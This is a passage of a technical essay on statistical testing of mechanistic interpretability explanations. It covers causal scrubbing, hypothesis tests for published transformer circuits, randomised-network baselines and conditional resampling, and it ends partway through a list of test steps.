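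Suppose a researcher gets A right but thinks that B carries only y. Take the reference 110 (x = 1, y = 1, z = 0), whose correct answer is 1. A's donor must have x = 1, so A always outputs 1. B's donor must have y = 1, which leaves 010, 011, 110 and 111. Two of these make B output 0, which gives the correct total, and the other two make B output 1, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.5, as it is for the other three references with y = 1. When y = 0, B outputs 0 on the reference and on every permitted donor, so the loss is 0. Averaging over all eight references gives L_scrubbed = 0.25, and the fraction recovered is (0.875 − 0.25)/0.875, or 71%.

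| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A carries x, B carries "y and z are both 1" (true) | 0 | 100% |
| A carries x, B carries y | 0.25 | 71% |
| A carries x, B doesn't matter | 0.375 | 57% |
| A carries "y and z are both 1", B carries x | 0.875 | 0% |
| The output is the right sum (nothing about A or B) | 0 | 100% |

The procedure ranks the first four hypotheses sensibly, but it still gives 57% to the hypothesis that B is irrelevant and 100% to a hypothesis with no claims about the components.

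### The original case studies

The team first applied the method to a small transformer with three layers of two heads, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. They believed that two heads, 1.0 and 2.0 (layer 1 and layer 2, head 0), check whether the string opens with "(" and has equal numbers of each parenthesis. A third, head 2.1, was supposed to check that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Chan and colleagues report these results, each from 2,000 scrubbed runs:

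| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| The three heads carry these checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| … and how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| … and how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Scores fell as the claims became more detailed, because detailed claims permit more swaps. Testing the full hypothesis meant combining as many as 51 different inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

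The other study concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, they raise the probability of "B". The team tested the standard account of these heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs. In this account, an earlier head marks each token with its predecessor, and the induction head looks for a token marked "A". This account recovered only 35% of the loss. The team then revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allow information to flow along more paths, and treat three first-layer heads as special cases. The revised account recovered 86%.

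These two sets of percentages are on different scales. For the induction heads, 0% was the loss when those heads' outputs were taken from another text (0.213), and 100% was the loss of the intact model (0.160). The scale therefore covers a loss difference of 0.053, and recovering 35% of it leaves an excess loss of about 0.034. If 0% had been set at a loss of 1.0 (an invented figure), the same hypothesis with the same excess loss would have scored 96%.

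The scale for the parenthesis checker is generous for a different reason. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a forecaster who ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. On the team's scale, this forecaster recovers 87%, compared with 72% for the full hypothesis. Chan and colleagues knew that shuffled answers give a higher loss than an uninformed but calibrated guess. They chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, and a scrubbed network stays confident even when it is wrong. The full hypothesis beats the forecaster on accuracy, with 82% against the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". Even so, the 72% can't be read as the share of the computation that the hypothesis explains. Rescaling accuracy in the same way, with shuffled answers at 0%, gives the hypothesis 54%.

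### Which parts of a test it has

The implicit null hypothesis is an average one, that the permitted swaps leave the expected loss unchanged. The difference between the scrubbed and the original loss is a natural effect size. Taken literally, the null is false for every explanation in the table. Even the best one had an excess loss of 0.30, ten times its standard error of 0.03. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to permit only swaps between inputs that agree exactly on a variable while accepting, in practice, hypotheses that fail to preserve performance exactly.

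If only a score of 100% passes, a team that wants to accept some lower scores needs a threshold, which the method does not supply. The method also lacks a reference distribution. Shuffling the answers resembles a permutation test, but the null hypothesis for that shuffle is that the network's outputs are unrelated to the correct answers, which a network with 99.99% accuracy clearly refutes. The shuffle does not show how well a wrong explanation of the same network typically scores, so the tester cannot calculate an error rate.

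Chan and colleagues themselves found that scores were never obviously good or bad, only better or worse than other scores. Their hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check only for equal numbers of parentheses scored 88%. Adding the condition about the opening parenthesis raised the score to 93%, but they could not have told from the 88% alone that a condition was missing. A few months after publication, one author wrote in the discussion of Redwood Research's post that the biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret such numbers. The author could not say whether scores of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor gaps.

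### Gains and losses can cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on small artificial programs whose workings are known. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. The researchers scored all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the first two digits, which changes none of the steps, left the score perfect.

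They also found false hypotheses that pass. One program sums a list whose last element is either 1 or −1, but always returns a total 2 too high, so its mean absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces that element with the last element of a random donor list. Half the time the two are equal and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time the swap lowers the total by 2, making the error 0, and a quarter of the time it raises the total by 2, making the error 4. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, on a scale where the error of 6 for random labels counts as 0%.

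Their other example is weaker. A program receives two random bits, and the correct answer is 1 when they differ. The program returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The program and the scrubbed version are both wrong half the time, which the researchers count as full recovery. But random labels are also wrong half the time, so the recovery formula gives 0/0. The example mainly shows that scrubbing can't test explanations of a program that performs at chance level.

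This kind of cancellation can happen only if the network makes errors, because a swap can only improve an output that was already wrong. It also depends on the loss function. With squared error, scrubbing the adding program raises the loss from 4 to 6. A tester who looked at the loss would notice the mistake, but the hypothesis would still recover 96% of the loss, because one element of size 1 contributes little to the total. Comparing losses run by run works better. Half of the runs change by 2, so the mean absolute change is 1, whereas a true hypothesis would give 0. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual samples for this reason, and report that researchers at Redwood had started to do so.

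A subtler form of cancellation appeared in the parenthesis checker. Head 2.1 reads a sum of several terms at each position in the string. When Chan and colleagues took the whole sum from one donor, the hypothesis recovered 77%. Splitting the sum into two parts with separate donors raised this to 81%, and four parts raised it to 84%, even though the more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy. Some donors carried stray evidence that the string was unbalanced, and mixing terms from different donors diluted it. Chan and colleagues consider these gains unjustified. Leaving out the IOI heads that make the right answer less likely can also make an explanation look better than it is.

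### Equal behaviour and coarse hypotheses

Causal scrubbing uses a hypothesised variable only to decide which inputs agree, so any two descriptions that sort the inputs into the same groups permit the same swaps and get the same score. In an example from Scheurer and colleagues, a program takes two numbers between 1 and 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis is that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. These conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss is 0, against 0.49 for random labels. Yet the program computes two reciprocals that the hypothesis doesn't mention. The two conditions give different answers when x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −3, so relying on the hypothesis outside the tested range can lead to wrong predictions. The opposite hypothesis, x₀ ≤ x₁, would also score perfectly, because two inputs that agree on a condition also agree on its negation.

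This blind spot has limits. In the small network above, the true hypothesis and the one that exchanges the roles of A and B describe the same sum, yet they score 100% and 0%. The scrub can separate them because both make claims about the individual components. Similarly, one of the method's authors replied to Scheurer and colleagues that scrubbing can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis gives the algorithm's steps separate variables. It fails to distinguish them when the hypothesis covers the whole computation with a single variable.

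Coarse hypotheses also score well because they permit few swaps and so make weak predictions. Very detailed variables can have the same effect. If B supposedly carries all three bits of the input, the only permitted donor is the reference itself, so the swap changes nothing and the score is perfect. Real datasets produce such cases by accident. Redwood Research gives the example of a variable that records a particular first name at three positions in a text and a particular surname at three others, a combination that probably only one text on the web would match. The test also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. A recovered-loss figure should therefore be reported with the number of different donors the hypothesis allowed.

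One remedy is to check the intermediate steps directly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that causal scrubbing compares outputs and does not confirm that each step of the explanation corresponds to a step in the network. They require the researcher to divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, and to supply functions that translate activations into the explanation's variables and back. The tester then checks how often the translated activation equals the variable after each step, and how often the network's answer stays the same when the explanation's result for a step replaces the network's own. If the reciprocals had their own step, the researcher would have to say what it computes. But the researcher still chooses the division and could choose a coarse one.

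Another remedy is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The tester makes the same intervention on the network and the explanation and compares the effects, so the explanation has to predict how the output changes. The negated hypothesis about x₀ and x₁ would fail immediately. But Palumbo and colleagues point out that the score researchers usually compute under this framework doesn't evaluate the internal representations directly either.

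### The authors' replies

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, responded to Scheurer and colleagues by describing causal scrubbing as a way to compute a strong prediction of a hypothesis, which the researcher can then compare with the truth. As with any significance test, a failure counts against the hypothesis but a pass proves little, because a false hypothesis can still yield true predictions. Shlegeris rejected the complaint that the method is too strict, though he was unsure how bad a middling score is.

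Shlegeris also suggested choosing the permitted set of swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst, rather than choosing at random. For instance, an opponent could require all the terms feeding head 2.1 to come from one donor, which would bring the 84% back down to 77%. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that a worst-case score would avoid their main examples of cancellation, but expected it to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. The score would also depend on how hard the opponent searches.

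Chan and colleagues defend comparing expected loss rather than the full distributions of outputs. They argue that if part of a network's behaviour is noise, a full comparison would force the researcher to explain the noise, and even a randomly initialised network would need an explanation. Matching the full behaviour would still not prove that the claims about the internals are right. A reply in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a further reason: researchers may want to know why a model does well on average so that they can predict whether it will do well on new data. Random interference between features doesn't help with that prediction, so an explanation shouldn't be penalised for leaving it out.

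The argument is sound when the omitted part is noise and stays noise on the new data. The adding program shows how this condition can fail. If its last element becomes 9 or −9 instead of 1 or −1, the program's error is still 2, but the error under the scrub rises to 10. An effect that cancelled on the first dataset dominates on the second, and a tester who had only the first dataset's average would have had no warning. Expected loss is a reasonable estimand for the claim that a hypothesis explains average performance on these inputs, but a claim about the mechanism also needs the run-by-run differences.

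In a retrospective comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris wrote that causal scrubbing's main contribution was negative results, including mediocre scores for explanations of the IOI task, and that these contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability. He thought few others had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter disagreed in part, citing several uses on very small models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

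### Turning it into a test

A tester first has to state a tolerance for the excess loss and then, as in an equivalence test, try to reject the hypothesis that the true excess is at least that large. Stating the tolerance in units of loss avoids the arbitrary zero point of the percentage scale.

The excess then needs an interval that covers the choice of both inputs and donors. Suppose the tester draws n reference inputs and scrubs each of them m times with fresh donors. The standard error of the average excess loss is

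√[(V_inputs + V_donors / m) / n]

where V_inputs is the variance of the expected excess from one input to another, and V_donors is the average variance between repeated scrubs of the same input. For the hypothesis that B carries only y, V_inputs is 0.0625 and V_donors is 0.125. With 100 inputs and one scrub each, the standard error is 0.043. Ten scrubs each reduce it to 0.027, and no number of further donors can bring it below 0.025. Beyond that point only new inputs help. The published results came close to providing such intervals. From the standard errors that Chan and colleagues give for the losses, the 72% for the full parenthesis hypothesis has a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 75%, if the errors of the two losses are independent.

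Palumbo and colleagues combine a tolerance with a confidence interval. They call an explanation ε-accurate if each of their checks fails with probability at most ε, and they estimate that probability with an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. If a check fails on 12 of 1,000 inputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%, which is enough to show that the explanation meets a tolerance of 3% but not 2%. Each check tests whether two values are equal on a given input, so failures on different inputs can't cancel out, but outputs and variables must be discrete.

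The tester also has to score rival hypotheses on the same inputs, with the same tolerance, because an interval doesn't show whether a wrong explanation would have scored as well. Chan and colleagues did this once for the parenthesis checker. Their hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on an earlier head, 0.0, recovered 88%, while a rival hypothesis in which head 0.0 is irrelevant to them recovered 84%. Chan and colleagues describe the difference as significant, and it supports their claim about head 0.0, but only 4 of the 88 percentage points depend on that claim. In the induction study, they paired each text with the same donor in every experiment, which removes much of the random variation from such comparisons. One well-chosen rival can test one claim this way, but the tester needs a population of wrong explanations to estimate how often they reach a given score.

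## Choosing what to compare a circuit with

A tester can look for wrong explanations among the other circuits of the same network or in networks that never learned the behaviour. Shi and colleagues took the first approach in October 2024, when they ran five tests on six published circuits.

Two of those circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which parts of the transformer carry out the program. One program reverses a list, and the other computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Researchers found the other four circuits by experiment in trained networks. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The induction circuit is in a two-layer model without MLPs,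 and the docstring circuit is in a four-layer model without MLPs that predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

### The five tests

Knocking out a circuit means ablating it and leaving the rest of the network intact. A random circuit is a set of edges that the tester assembles at random.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What the tester draws at random | A circuit passes if the tester |
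|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Prompts | retains the null |
| Independence | The network's score without the circuit is independent of its score with it | Prompts | retains the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a useless edge does, over 90% of the time | Useless edges | retains the null for every edge |
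| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Random circuits | rejects the null |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one, at most 90% of the time | Random circuits | rejects the null |

All four circuits from trained networks fail the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. The test ignores the size of the gaps, so a circuit can fail it and still recover most of the average logit difference. Under a literal reading of the formula, a perfect circuit would also fail, because it ties with the model on every input and never outscores it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues left the Tracr circuits out of the calculation and counted them as passing. Counting each tie as half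 a win would let a perfect circuit pass.

The independence test starts from the idea that a network without its circuit should know nothing about the task. Let aᵢ be the score of the knocked-out network on prompt i, and bᵢ the score of the full network. The statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether prompts with similar values of a also tend to have similar values of b. The tester first converts the distance between each pair of scores into a similarity, for example with

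K_ij = exp(−(aᵢ − aⱼ)² / 2ρ²)

where the bandwidth ρ determines how close two scores must be to count as similar. L_ij is the same quantity for b. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero, the tester computes

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K_ij L_ij

over all pairs of prompts. The result is close to zero if the scores are independent. Unlike a correlation, HSIC also detects curved relationships, such as a knocked-out network that does well only where the full network's score is middling. For the reference distribution, the tester shuffles the b values among the prompts many times and recomputes HSIC. The shuffle is legitimate if the prompts are independent draws, because under the null hypothesis any pairing of a's and b's is then equally likely.

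The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669, while the IOI and docstring circuits failed with 0.01 and the greater-than circuit with 0.000. (The published algorithm omits the added 1, so it can return exactly zero.) Yet HSIC, to three decimals, was 0.001 for the induction, IOI and docstring circuits and 0.000 for greater-than, so the smallest measured dependence came with the smallest p-value. HSIC is hard to compare between tasks because it depends on the spread of the scores and the bandwidth. But the induction data consist of only 40 text sequences, so a lack of power could explain that circuit's pass just as well as true independence.

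Rejection is ambiguous too, because the two scores can be dependent even if the knocked-out network can no longer do the task. Suppose GPT-2 small gives some names a higher probability than others in any sentence. That difference would raise and lower the score on the same prompts with or without the IOI circuit. By contrast, a compiled network that always gives the right output has the same score on every input, and a constant is independent of everything, so that network would pass whichever circuit the tester removed. The p-values of 1.000 for both Tracr circuits fit this explanation. Of the Tracr results, only the one for minimality seems to be much evidence for the tests, although Shi and colleagues take the Tracr results as support.

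### Inflated circuits

To find out whether an edge is spare, the tester needs to know how much the score changes when a useless edge disappears. Nobody knows in advance which edges of a circuit are useless, so Shi and colleagues manufacture some. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, which gives an "inflated" circuit, and then remove one of the new edges. For an edge e in a circuit C, the effect of removal is

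δ(e, C) = average over prompts of |score of C − score of C without e|

They collected 10,000 of these reference values for IOI and greater-than, and 1,000 for each of the other circuits. They then compared every real edge with the reference values, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges. An edge counts as spare if the test rejects the hypothesis that its effect exceeds more than 90% of the reference values.

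Shi and colleagues found unnecessary edges in the IOI and greater-than circuits, but none in the induction and Tracr circuits. They confirmed this by deleting edges in order, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, as expected of a circuit in which some heads make the right answer less likely.

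The method assumes that the added path is useless. But a random path through GPT-2 small may pass through a backup head or another part that helps with the task. The reference effects would then be too large, and real edges would seem unnecessary by comparison. In the docstring circuit, the reference effects were instead all close to zero. Almost any edge can exceed a reference that small, yet Shi and colleagues could remove a few of the circuit's edges without affecting its faithfulness. Stating a minimum effect in advance, in units of the score, would guard against both errors.

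With the 90% quantile as its threshold, the test also treats some spare edges as necessary. If a spare edge in the original circuit behaves exactly like the added ones, its effect has a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth of the reference distribution.

### The results, and a reversed caption

| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
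| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency (size of the random circuits, as a share of the model) | – | Pass (30%) | Pass (90%) | Pass (90%) | Pass (30%) |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from outside the candidate | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

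In the first three rows of the original paper's main results table, a tick means that the circuit passed the test, which for these three tests means that the null hypothesis was not rejected. The caption, which is the same in the conference version, states that a tick means the null was rejected and a cross means it was not, but the results don't fit this. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is far too high to reject the null, and a cross for equivalence although it outscored the model on only 3% of prompts. The appendix also states that a circuit passes the independence test when the null is retained.

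The docstring circuit's minimality result is also reported inconsistently. The results table and main text report a pass, but the appendix reports that only the induction and Tracr circuits passed and that fewer than half of the docstring edges differed significantly from the reference. The appendix may describe an older run. According to blei-lab's *Circuitry*, the software package for these tests, some results changed between a workshop version and the final paper, after the team rewrote the code and began counting edges differently. The package's notes recommend the final version, but that version contains both conflicting statements.

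### Beating 96 of 100 random circuits

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. At the boundary of the null hypothesis, the candidate is more faithful than exactly 90% of all possible random circuits, so the count follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a success probability of 0.9. The chance of a count of 95 or more is then 5.8%, and the chance of 96 or more is 2.4%, so the candidate must beat at least 96 random circuits to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The partial necessity test uses the same rule, but it counts how many random circuits do less damage when knocked out than the candidate does.

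| Share of all random circuits that the candidate beats | Chance of passing with 100 draws |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

A candidate that beats 95% of random circuits thus fails more often than it passes. With 1,000 draws, it would need to beat only about 92% of them, so it would pass almost every time. Shi and colleagues report that their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card, so testers have little reason to stop at 100.

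The rank formula for a p-value gives the same cut-off as the binomial test at this sample size. If 4 of the 100 random circuits do at least as well as the candidate, p = (1 + 4)/101 = 0.0495, and if 5 do, p = 0.059. But the rank formula tests a different null hypothesis, that the candidate is one more draw from the same population as the random circuits. To reject it, the candidate must rank in the top 5% however many circuits the tester draws, which means beating at least 951 out of 1,000. The binomial test checks for evidence that the candidate ranks above the 90th percentile, so the share of random circuits the candidate must beat falls towards 90% as the number of draws grows.

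Both p-values account for the random sampling of circuits but not of prompts. All 100 comparisons use the same estimate of the candidate's faithfulness, so prompts that happen to suit the candidate help it in every comparison. Suppose a candidate ranks at the 85th percentile over all possible prompts but at the 97th on the prompts in the sample. It will beat about 97 of 100 random circuits and pass. To detect the error, the tester has to score the candidate and the random circuits on new prompts.

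### How hard random circuits are to beat

Random circuits of the candidate's size are easy to beat. The IOI circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and a random set of 26 heads has about a 0.5% chance of including any three particular heads. The IOI task needs several groups of heads that pass information to one another, so nearly every random selection interrupts that flow of information. Beating such circuits shows that the candidate is better than an arbitrary set of components. Shi and colleagues describe this as an easier but important version of the test. A badly flawed circuit could pass it if it contained a few of the right heads. Altered versions of a known circuit provide a much stricter test. Under mean ablation, the faithfulness score ranked such versions of the IOI circuit wrongly in about a third of comparisons.

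Shi and colleagues make the test harder by enlarging the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Some of this difference may come from the size of the candidates, since the docstring and induction circuits have fewer edges. If a random circuit keeps each edge of the model with probability 0.9, it will contain all of a 10-edge candidate 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but all of a 100-edge candidate only about once in 38,000 times. A small candidate is therefore often compared with random circuits that include all of its edges, which almost never happens with a large one.

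Shi and colleagues recognise that a larger random circuit may contain the candidate, and they expect such a circuit to do about as well. If a fraction η of the random circuits contain it, a tester can reasonably demand only that the candidate beat a share 1 − η of them. In the 10-edge example the limit would be 65%, and even a perfect circuit would fail a test set at the 90% quantile. They also use this reasoning to check candidates. If the candidate is the whole mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two had similar results in the sufficiency test.

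The comparison also depends on how the tester builds random circuits. Shi and colleagues take random walks from the input to the output and add the resulting paths until the circuit has enough edges. Every edge then lies on a complete path, but some edges are more likely to be included than others. For example, a network might have an input, a component A, a later component B and an output, with each part connected to everything after it. If each step of a walk picks among the available edges with equal probability, half of the walks use the edge from B to the output and only a sixth use the edge from A to B.

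The imbalance is far greater in a large model. In a graph of GPT-2 small with 144 heads and 12 MLPs, such a walk would pass through the last MLP half the time. It would pass through any given first-layer head only once in 157 walks, because it can reach that head only on the first step, when it chooses among 156 components and the output. Small random circuits would therefore consist mostly of late parts of the network, and a candidate that needs early heads could outperform them for that reason alone. The same bias affects the minimality test, in which added paths would rarely provide a useless edge between two early heads. A tester can reduce this bias by drawing random circuits that match the candidate's number of edges between each pair of layers.

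Circuit size can be measured in more than one way, and Shi and colleagues caution that their sufficiency and partial necessity tests are sensitive to which measure is used. Counting edges differently can change which random circuits are the same size as the circuit being tested, and therefore which are fair comparisons.

### When removing more does less damage

Partial necessity has two versions. In the first, the tester draws random circuits only from edges outside the candidate, so a pass shows that the candidate's edges matter more than the others. All four circuits passed this version. In the second, the tester draws from the whole model, so a random circuit may include some of the candidate's edges. The docstring circuit then no longer did significantly more damage than the random circuits.

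Shi and colleagues then increased the size of the random circuits, expecting that removing them would eventually do more damage than removing the candidate. For IOI and greater-than, it never did, and even knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the candidate circuit alone. They found this with symmetric token replacement but not with zero ablation, where the candidate's relative importance declined steadily as the random circuits grew.

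The IOI donors help explain how this is possible. Shi and colleagues took them from sentences with other names, such as Sarah, Jamie and April. Replacing every activation with one from such a donor brings the logit difference from about 3.56 to about 0, so the damage, which is the squared gap, is about 12.7. If only the circuit's activations come from the donor, the network combines parts of two sentences, and the damage can be greater than 12.7. A logit difference of −1, for example, gives a squared gap of 20.8. Under this kind of replacement, more damage may mean that the network has moved towards the wrong name rather than lost the ability to do the task.

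Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A tester who uses it anyway would be wise to report the damage from knocking out the whole model alongside the damage from knocking out the candidate circuit. If knocking out the candidate does more damage, then the damage score does not measure how much of the mechanism is gone.

### Networks that never learned the task

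The candidate also differs from random circuits because researchers searched for it, perhaps examining thousands of possibilities, and a search can find something that looks good even where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reference distribution that accounts for the search. The tester applies the whole interpretability method to the trained network and to B randomised versions of it, scores the best explanation from each, and computes the p-value from the rank of the trained network's score. Twenty randomised versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

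The paper lists several ways to randomise and points out that they answer different questions. The table spells these out.

| Null | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation: new random weights throughout | The architecture | Would the method find an equally good explanation in a network that had learned nothing? |
| Block-wise reinitialisation: new random weights in some blocks | The trained weights everywhere else, such as the word embeddings | Does the finding depend on what those blocks learned? |
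| Random rotation of the activations | All lengths and angles | Does the finding depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the early part of training | Does the finding depend on what the network learned later? |

Some of these nulls are useless for some methods. A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations, so it can undo a rotation by changing its weights. Its accuracy is therefore essentially the same on rotated activations as on the originals, and comparing the two cannot show that the network learned anything. But a rotation is a demanding null for the claim that one neuron detects French text, because rotating spreads each neuron's information over many others.

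Shuffling labels can also mean two things. In the table, it means shuffling the labels that a probe has to predict, which is an ordinary permutation test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) instead shuffles the labels used to train the network itself. The researchers trained image classifiers this way to over 95% accuracy on the training set, which a large network can reach by memorising. They then compared saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification, with those from a network trained on the true labels. One method, guided backpropagation, still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant in the network trained on shuffled labels, so such a map can't be good evidence that a network has learned what digits look like.

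### The dead salmon experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test to three probing tasks, each with B = 100 randomised networks and tenfold cross-validation, which scores each probe on held-out data. Two of the tasks are the BERT probes for sentiment (1,000 sentences) and parts of speech (500 sentences). The part-of-speech probes were distinguishable from the random networks only at the middle layers and the sentiment probes at none, although the gap for sentiment widened towards the later layers.

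The third task concerns geography. Earlier work had found that a linear probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the place's name, which some took as a sign of an internal map. The researchers repeated this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised everything except the word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, about 100 standard deviations above guessing. After they had passed through all the random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained network's final layers outperformed the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

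The two comparisons lead to very different conclusions about the same probe. Most of the information it decodes is already in the embeddings, and the layers add only the much smaller difference between the trained and random versions of the network. That difference is real, but the p-value is a poor measure of its size because it can't fall below 1/101 with 100 random networks.

The choice of random network can matter as much as the decision to use one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of random network, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They studied sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a learned set of many thousands. They scored features by asking a language model to describe what activates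 each one, then checking how well the description identifies text that activates the feature.

Heap and colleagues compared trained networks with three kinds of randomised network. The first had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, the second was the same but kept the trained embeddings, and the third had the network's weights from before training. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, features from the randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. The networks with matched means and variances resembled the trained one more closely than the untrained network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the scale of the weights. If so, a tester who used only the untrained network could mistake a difference in scale for a sign of learned computation.

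Another control kept the trained weights but gave every word a fresh random embedding each time it appeared. Its features scored close to chance. Anyone who compared the trained network only with this control would have concluded that the scores reflect learning, even though any network with consistent embeddings could produce them.

Heap and colleagues found that a different statistic, the number of distinct tokens that activate each feature, did distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones. Only in the trained network did features become less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas. A trained network may therefore fail to outscore random networks because the score is a poor measure, even if the network has learned something.

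### Applying random networks to circuits

All these experiments concern probes, saliency maps and autoencoder features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents its test as suitable for circuits and names behavioural fidelity as a possible statistic, but its experiments cover only probes. It also cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when the weights were random, so the danger extends to circuits.

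Circuits bring an extra difficulty, because a random network doesn't perform the task. GPT-2 small with random weights has no consistent preference for Mary over John, so its average logit difference on IOI prompts is close to zero. The usual faithfulness ratio, F(C)/F(M), then has a denominator near zero and can take almost any value. If faithfulness is instead measured as a distance, and the random network's logit differences are all small, an empty circuit may match them almost perfectly. Random networks will then appear to have better circuits than the trained one. Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with a score based on recovered loss, which was meaningful only for the trained network because the random ones had a very poor loss with or without the autoencoder.

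One solution is to use null networks that have a behaviour to explain. A network that has memorised shuffled labels is accurate on its training examples, so a tester can search it for a circuit that reproduces its answers and compare that circuit's size and faithfulness with those of the original circuit. If the search finds an equally small and faithful circuit, finding one in the original network is no evidence that the original network has learned a general rule. A partly trained checkpoint that already does the task moderately well offers a similar comparison without more training. Both methods take more computation than drawing random circuits, because the tester has to repeat the search in every null network, and the first also requires training each null network from scratch.

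## Conditional or marginal resampling: what each one tests

Every resampling-based test of a circuit needs a distribution from which to draw replacement activations. Marginal resampling draws a replacement without regard to the rest of the network's state, for instance by taking a head's activation from any other IOI sentence. Conditional resampling draws it from the activation's distribution given the values of specified other variables, for instance by using only sentences with the same template.

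A network with two activations, A and B, shows how far the results can differ. Over ordinary prompts, both are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.9. The output is A, plus 1 when |A − B| exceeds 1.5. The difference A − B has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so 1.5 is 3.35 standard deviations from zero, and the extra 1 is added on about 0.08% of prompts.

In marginal resampling, the tester replaces B with its value on an unrelated prompt. The variance of the difference rises to 2, and the term fires on about 29% of prompts. In conditional resampling, the tester draws B from its distribution given A, which is normal with mean 0.9A and variance 0.19. The new pair has the same joint distribution as a real pair, so the term again fires on about 0.08% of prompts. B therefore looks like a substantial part of the computation under marginal resampling but almost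 irrelevant under conditional resampling.

### The conditional randomization test

Statisticians have a standard test built on conditional resampling. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced it to check whether an outcome Y is independent of a variable X given other variables Z, which means that X provides no further information about Y once Z is known. In the example, X is B, Y is the output and Z is A. The test has four steps:

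1. Record X, Y and Z on n independent observations, and compute a statistic T that is larger when X appears more useful for predicting Y.
2. For each observation, draw a new X from its distribution given that observation's Z, without using Y.
3. Recompute T with the new X and the original Y and Z.
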